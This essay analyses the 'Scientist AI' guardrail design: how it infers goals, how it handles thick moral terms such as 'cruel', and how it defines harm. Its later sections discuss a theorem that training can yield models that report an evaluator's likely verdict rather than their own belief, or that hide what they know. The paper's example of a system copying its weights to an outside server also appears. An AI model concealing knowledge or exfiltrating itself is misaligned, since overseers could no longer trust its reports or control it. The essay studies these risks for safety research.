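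The result doesn't fully apply to a Scientist AI. Armstrong and Mindermann use informal arguments to support the claim that sensible explanations are longer, and their measure of simplicity depends on the programming language in which the explanations are written. They also consider only one person's behaviour. A Scientist AI would have to explain millions of people and how their brains work, and one account of human psychology might be shorter than millions of separate lists of habits. It could also read what people say about their own wants and mistakes. But what people say is also behaviour, and the system would need some reason to treat it as sincere.

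Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people can judge each other's goals, and often agree. They conclude that people share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these "normative assumptions", and compare the need for them to Hume's point about "is" and "ought". They hope that a few such assumptions, with enough data, would be sufficient. Even a few are awkward for a design whose inputs are supposed to be purely epistemic, because a designer has to choose them.

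### "Torture is wrong" and "the governor was cruel"

Bengio and colleagues argue that sorting text into claims and facts doesn't take a side on whether moral claims can be true, because "A said 'torture is wrong'" is true or false on anybody's view. They treat "Red is the best colour" similarly, as evidence of the speaker's preference. They accept that if moral claims do have truth values, the system, like human scientists, has "no guarantee of convergence to the moral truth". Their argument for its accuracy doesn't cover moral claims.

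The reply works for the record of who said what. But the system must then include "x is true" among its latent variables whenever somebody asserts a claim x. If the labelling program treats "torture is wrong" as a claim, the Predictor has to give it a probability, and a user who asks in the factual form will get a moral verdict as a number. If the program treats the sentence as expressing an attitude, it needn't create that variable. Someone has to decide which sentences are claims, and that decision draws the line between facts and values.

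Thick terms make this harder, and Bengio and his co-authors don't discuss them. "The governor was cruel" looks like a claim, and it tells the reader something about how he treated people. The program could handle a newspaper's statement to that effect in several ways:

- It could treat the statement as a claim and infer "the governor was cruel" as a latent variable. This would explain the town's anger well, but a system that reports it as 93% likely is condemning him.
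- It could record only that the newspaper disapproved of the governor. This loses what he did, since the newspaper might have disapproved of his taxes.
- It could split the statement into a neutral description and an attitude. This needs the neutral counterpart of "cruel" that Hare thought possible and McDowell thought didn't exist.
- It could infer "most of the townspeople would call the governor cruel", which is true or false whatever one thinks of him.

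The last option is probably the best. The system would need to understand what the townspeople object to, but even McDowell accepts that an outsider can do this without sharing their attitude. Its answer would also name the people whose judgement it reports, so a user could ask about the governor's friends instead. But this works only when a user asks about somebody's opinion, and a guardrail has to select the question itself.

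### Asking about harm

The guardrail needs a definition of the harm it should prevent. Bengio and his co-authors say that choosing this definition is a normative decision that people should make. Like Jeffrey's scientist, the Predictor supplies only a probability, and the designers set the level of risk they will accept. The researchers concede that a definition of harm able to withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They say their design can work with an imperfect definition, because it affects only the guardrail and the safety analysis, not the Predictor's training.

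For some of the dangers that worry Bengio most, a plain description may be enough. One of the paper's examples is a system that copies its weights to an external server, and an engineer could check whether this had happened without deciding whether it was bad. But another example is severe mental-health harm to a chatbot's users. "Harm" is a thick term, "severe" is vague, and what counts as mental health depends on the kind of judgement that Alexandrova found in the science of well-being.

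Bengio told 80,000 Hours that nobody can write a mathematical formula for harm in matters involving people and society. His system would use the ordinary word "harm" and allow for its different possible meanings. When the intended meaning was uncertain, the system's estimated probability of harm would move away from 0 and 1, and the guardrail would probably reject the request.

Suppose a school wants to put cameras in its classrooms, and the guardrail rejects any action with more than a 5% chance of harm. (The actual design compares the odds of harm with and without the action, but the simpler rule shows the same thing.) The chance of harm is 1% if harm means physical injury, and 60% if it also includes loss of privacy. A system that gives the two meanings equal weight will estimate a 30.5% chance of harm and reject the cameras. A system that gives the broader meaning a weight of 5% will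 estimate just under 4% and approve them.

The decision therefore depends on the weights, which the system would have to learn largely from how people use the word "harm". Few writers in 1819 would have counted keeping women from voting as a harm, so a guardrail trained on their writing would give little weight to a meaning that includes it. Hedging makes the system cautious when writers disagree about what harm is, but not when they overlook the same harm. The system would have recorded the writers' slant as a fact about them, but that slant would then affect what it allows people to do.

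### Would the system report what it had worked out?

A system might correctly infer that the crowd at a protest was unarmed and still not report it. Getting a system to report what it has inferred is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a limit on how far training can solve this problem. They call an answer honest if the system itself assigns it the highest probability. An "evaluation simulator" instead gives the answer that its evaluator would consider most probable.

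Suppose an official inquiry uses constables' reports to grade a model's answers about protests. In every training case, the constables told the truth and the inquiry reached the right verdict. An honest model and a model that predicts the inquiry's verdict will give the same answers and so get the same grades. Their answers will differ only later, when they are asked about a protest where the constables lied.

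Friedl and colleagues prove two results about such cases. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that a model can learn to predict, every fully capable model will be a simulator, because honest answers would sometimes lose marks. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a simulator, provided that the training process does not favour some models over others that perform equally well. They say their results also apply to non-agentic systems like the Scientist AI.

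The July paper on the Scientist AI doesn't discuss the theorem, which appeared in June 2026, although Francis Rhys Ward is an author of both papers. It does address the general problem. The Scientist AI's latent variables are sentences in ordinary language, so a user can ask about them directly. A component called the Explainer must state which ones it relies on, and training penalises stated reasons whose probabilities don't fit together. A sentence with a hidden second meaning should also need a longer description and fit the rest of the data less well. Bengio and colleagues say this only partly mitigates the problem, because the network could hold beliefs it never puts into words.

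These replies bear on the theorem's condition, because a prior that prefers short explanations does favour some systems over others that fit the data equally well. The second result therefore doesn't directly refute the design, but the prior still has to favour the honest system. "The crowd was armed" could come to mean "a careful inquiry would conclude that the crowd was armed", and both meanings would fit if the inquiries in the records were always right. The literal meaning should be shorter to describe, because a description of what an inquiry would conclude normally has to cover the crowd as well as the inquiry. Nobody has proved this, but it seems a reasonable bet for claims about weapons.

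This is less likely to work for "the governor was cruel". A description of what people would conclude about him may be as short as any other, and on some views of thick terms, "cruel" doesn't refer to any further neutral fact. Friedl and his co-authors set such cases aside by assuming that the developers and the system share the same variables and that every question refers clearly to one of them.

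In his 2025 talk, Bengio made a more limited claim. He argued that with enough data and computing power, people could trust the system when it confidently called a statement true or false, though it might fail to reveal something it knew. He said this would be enough for safety, because a guardrail can reject whatever the system is unsure about. He admitted he couldn't completely rule out that the latent variables' meaning would drift during training, and suggested testing for this by checking that the system understands these sentences as an ordinary language model does. An ordinary model would be a good guide to what people mean by "armed", but its understanding of "harm" would come from the same slanted text.
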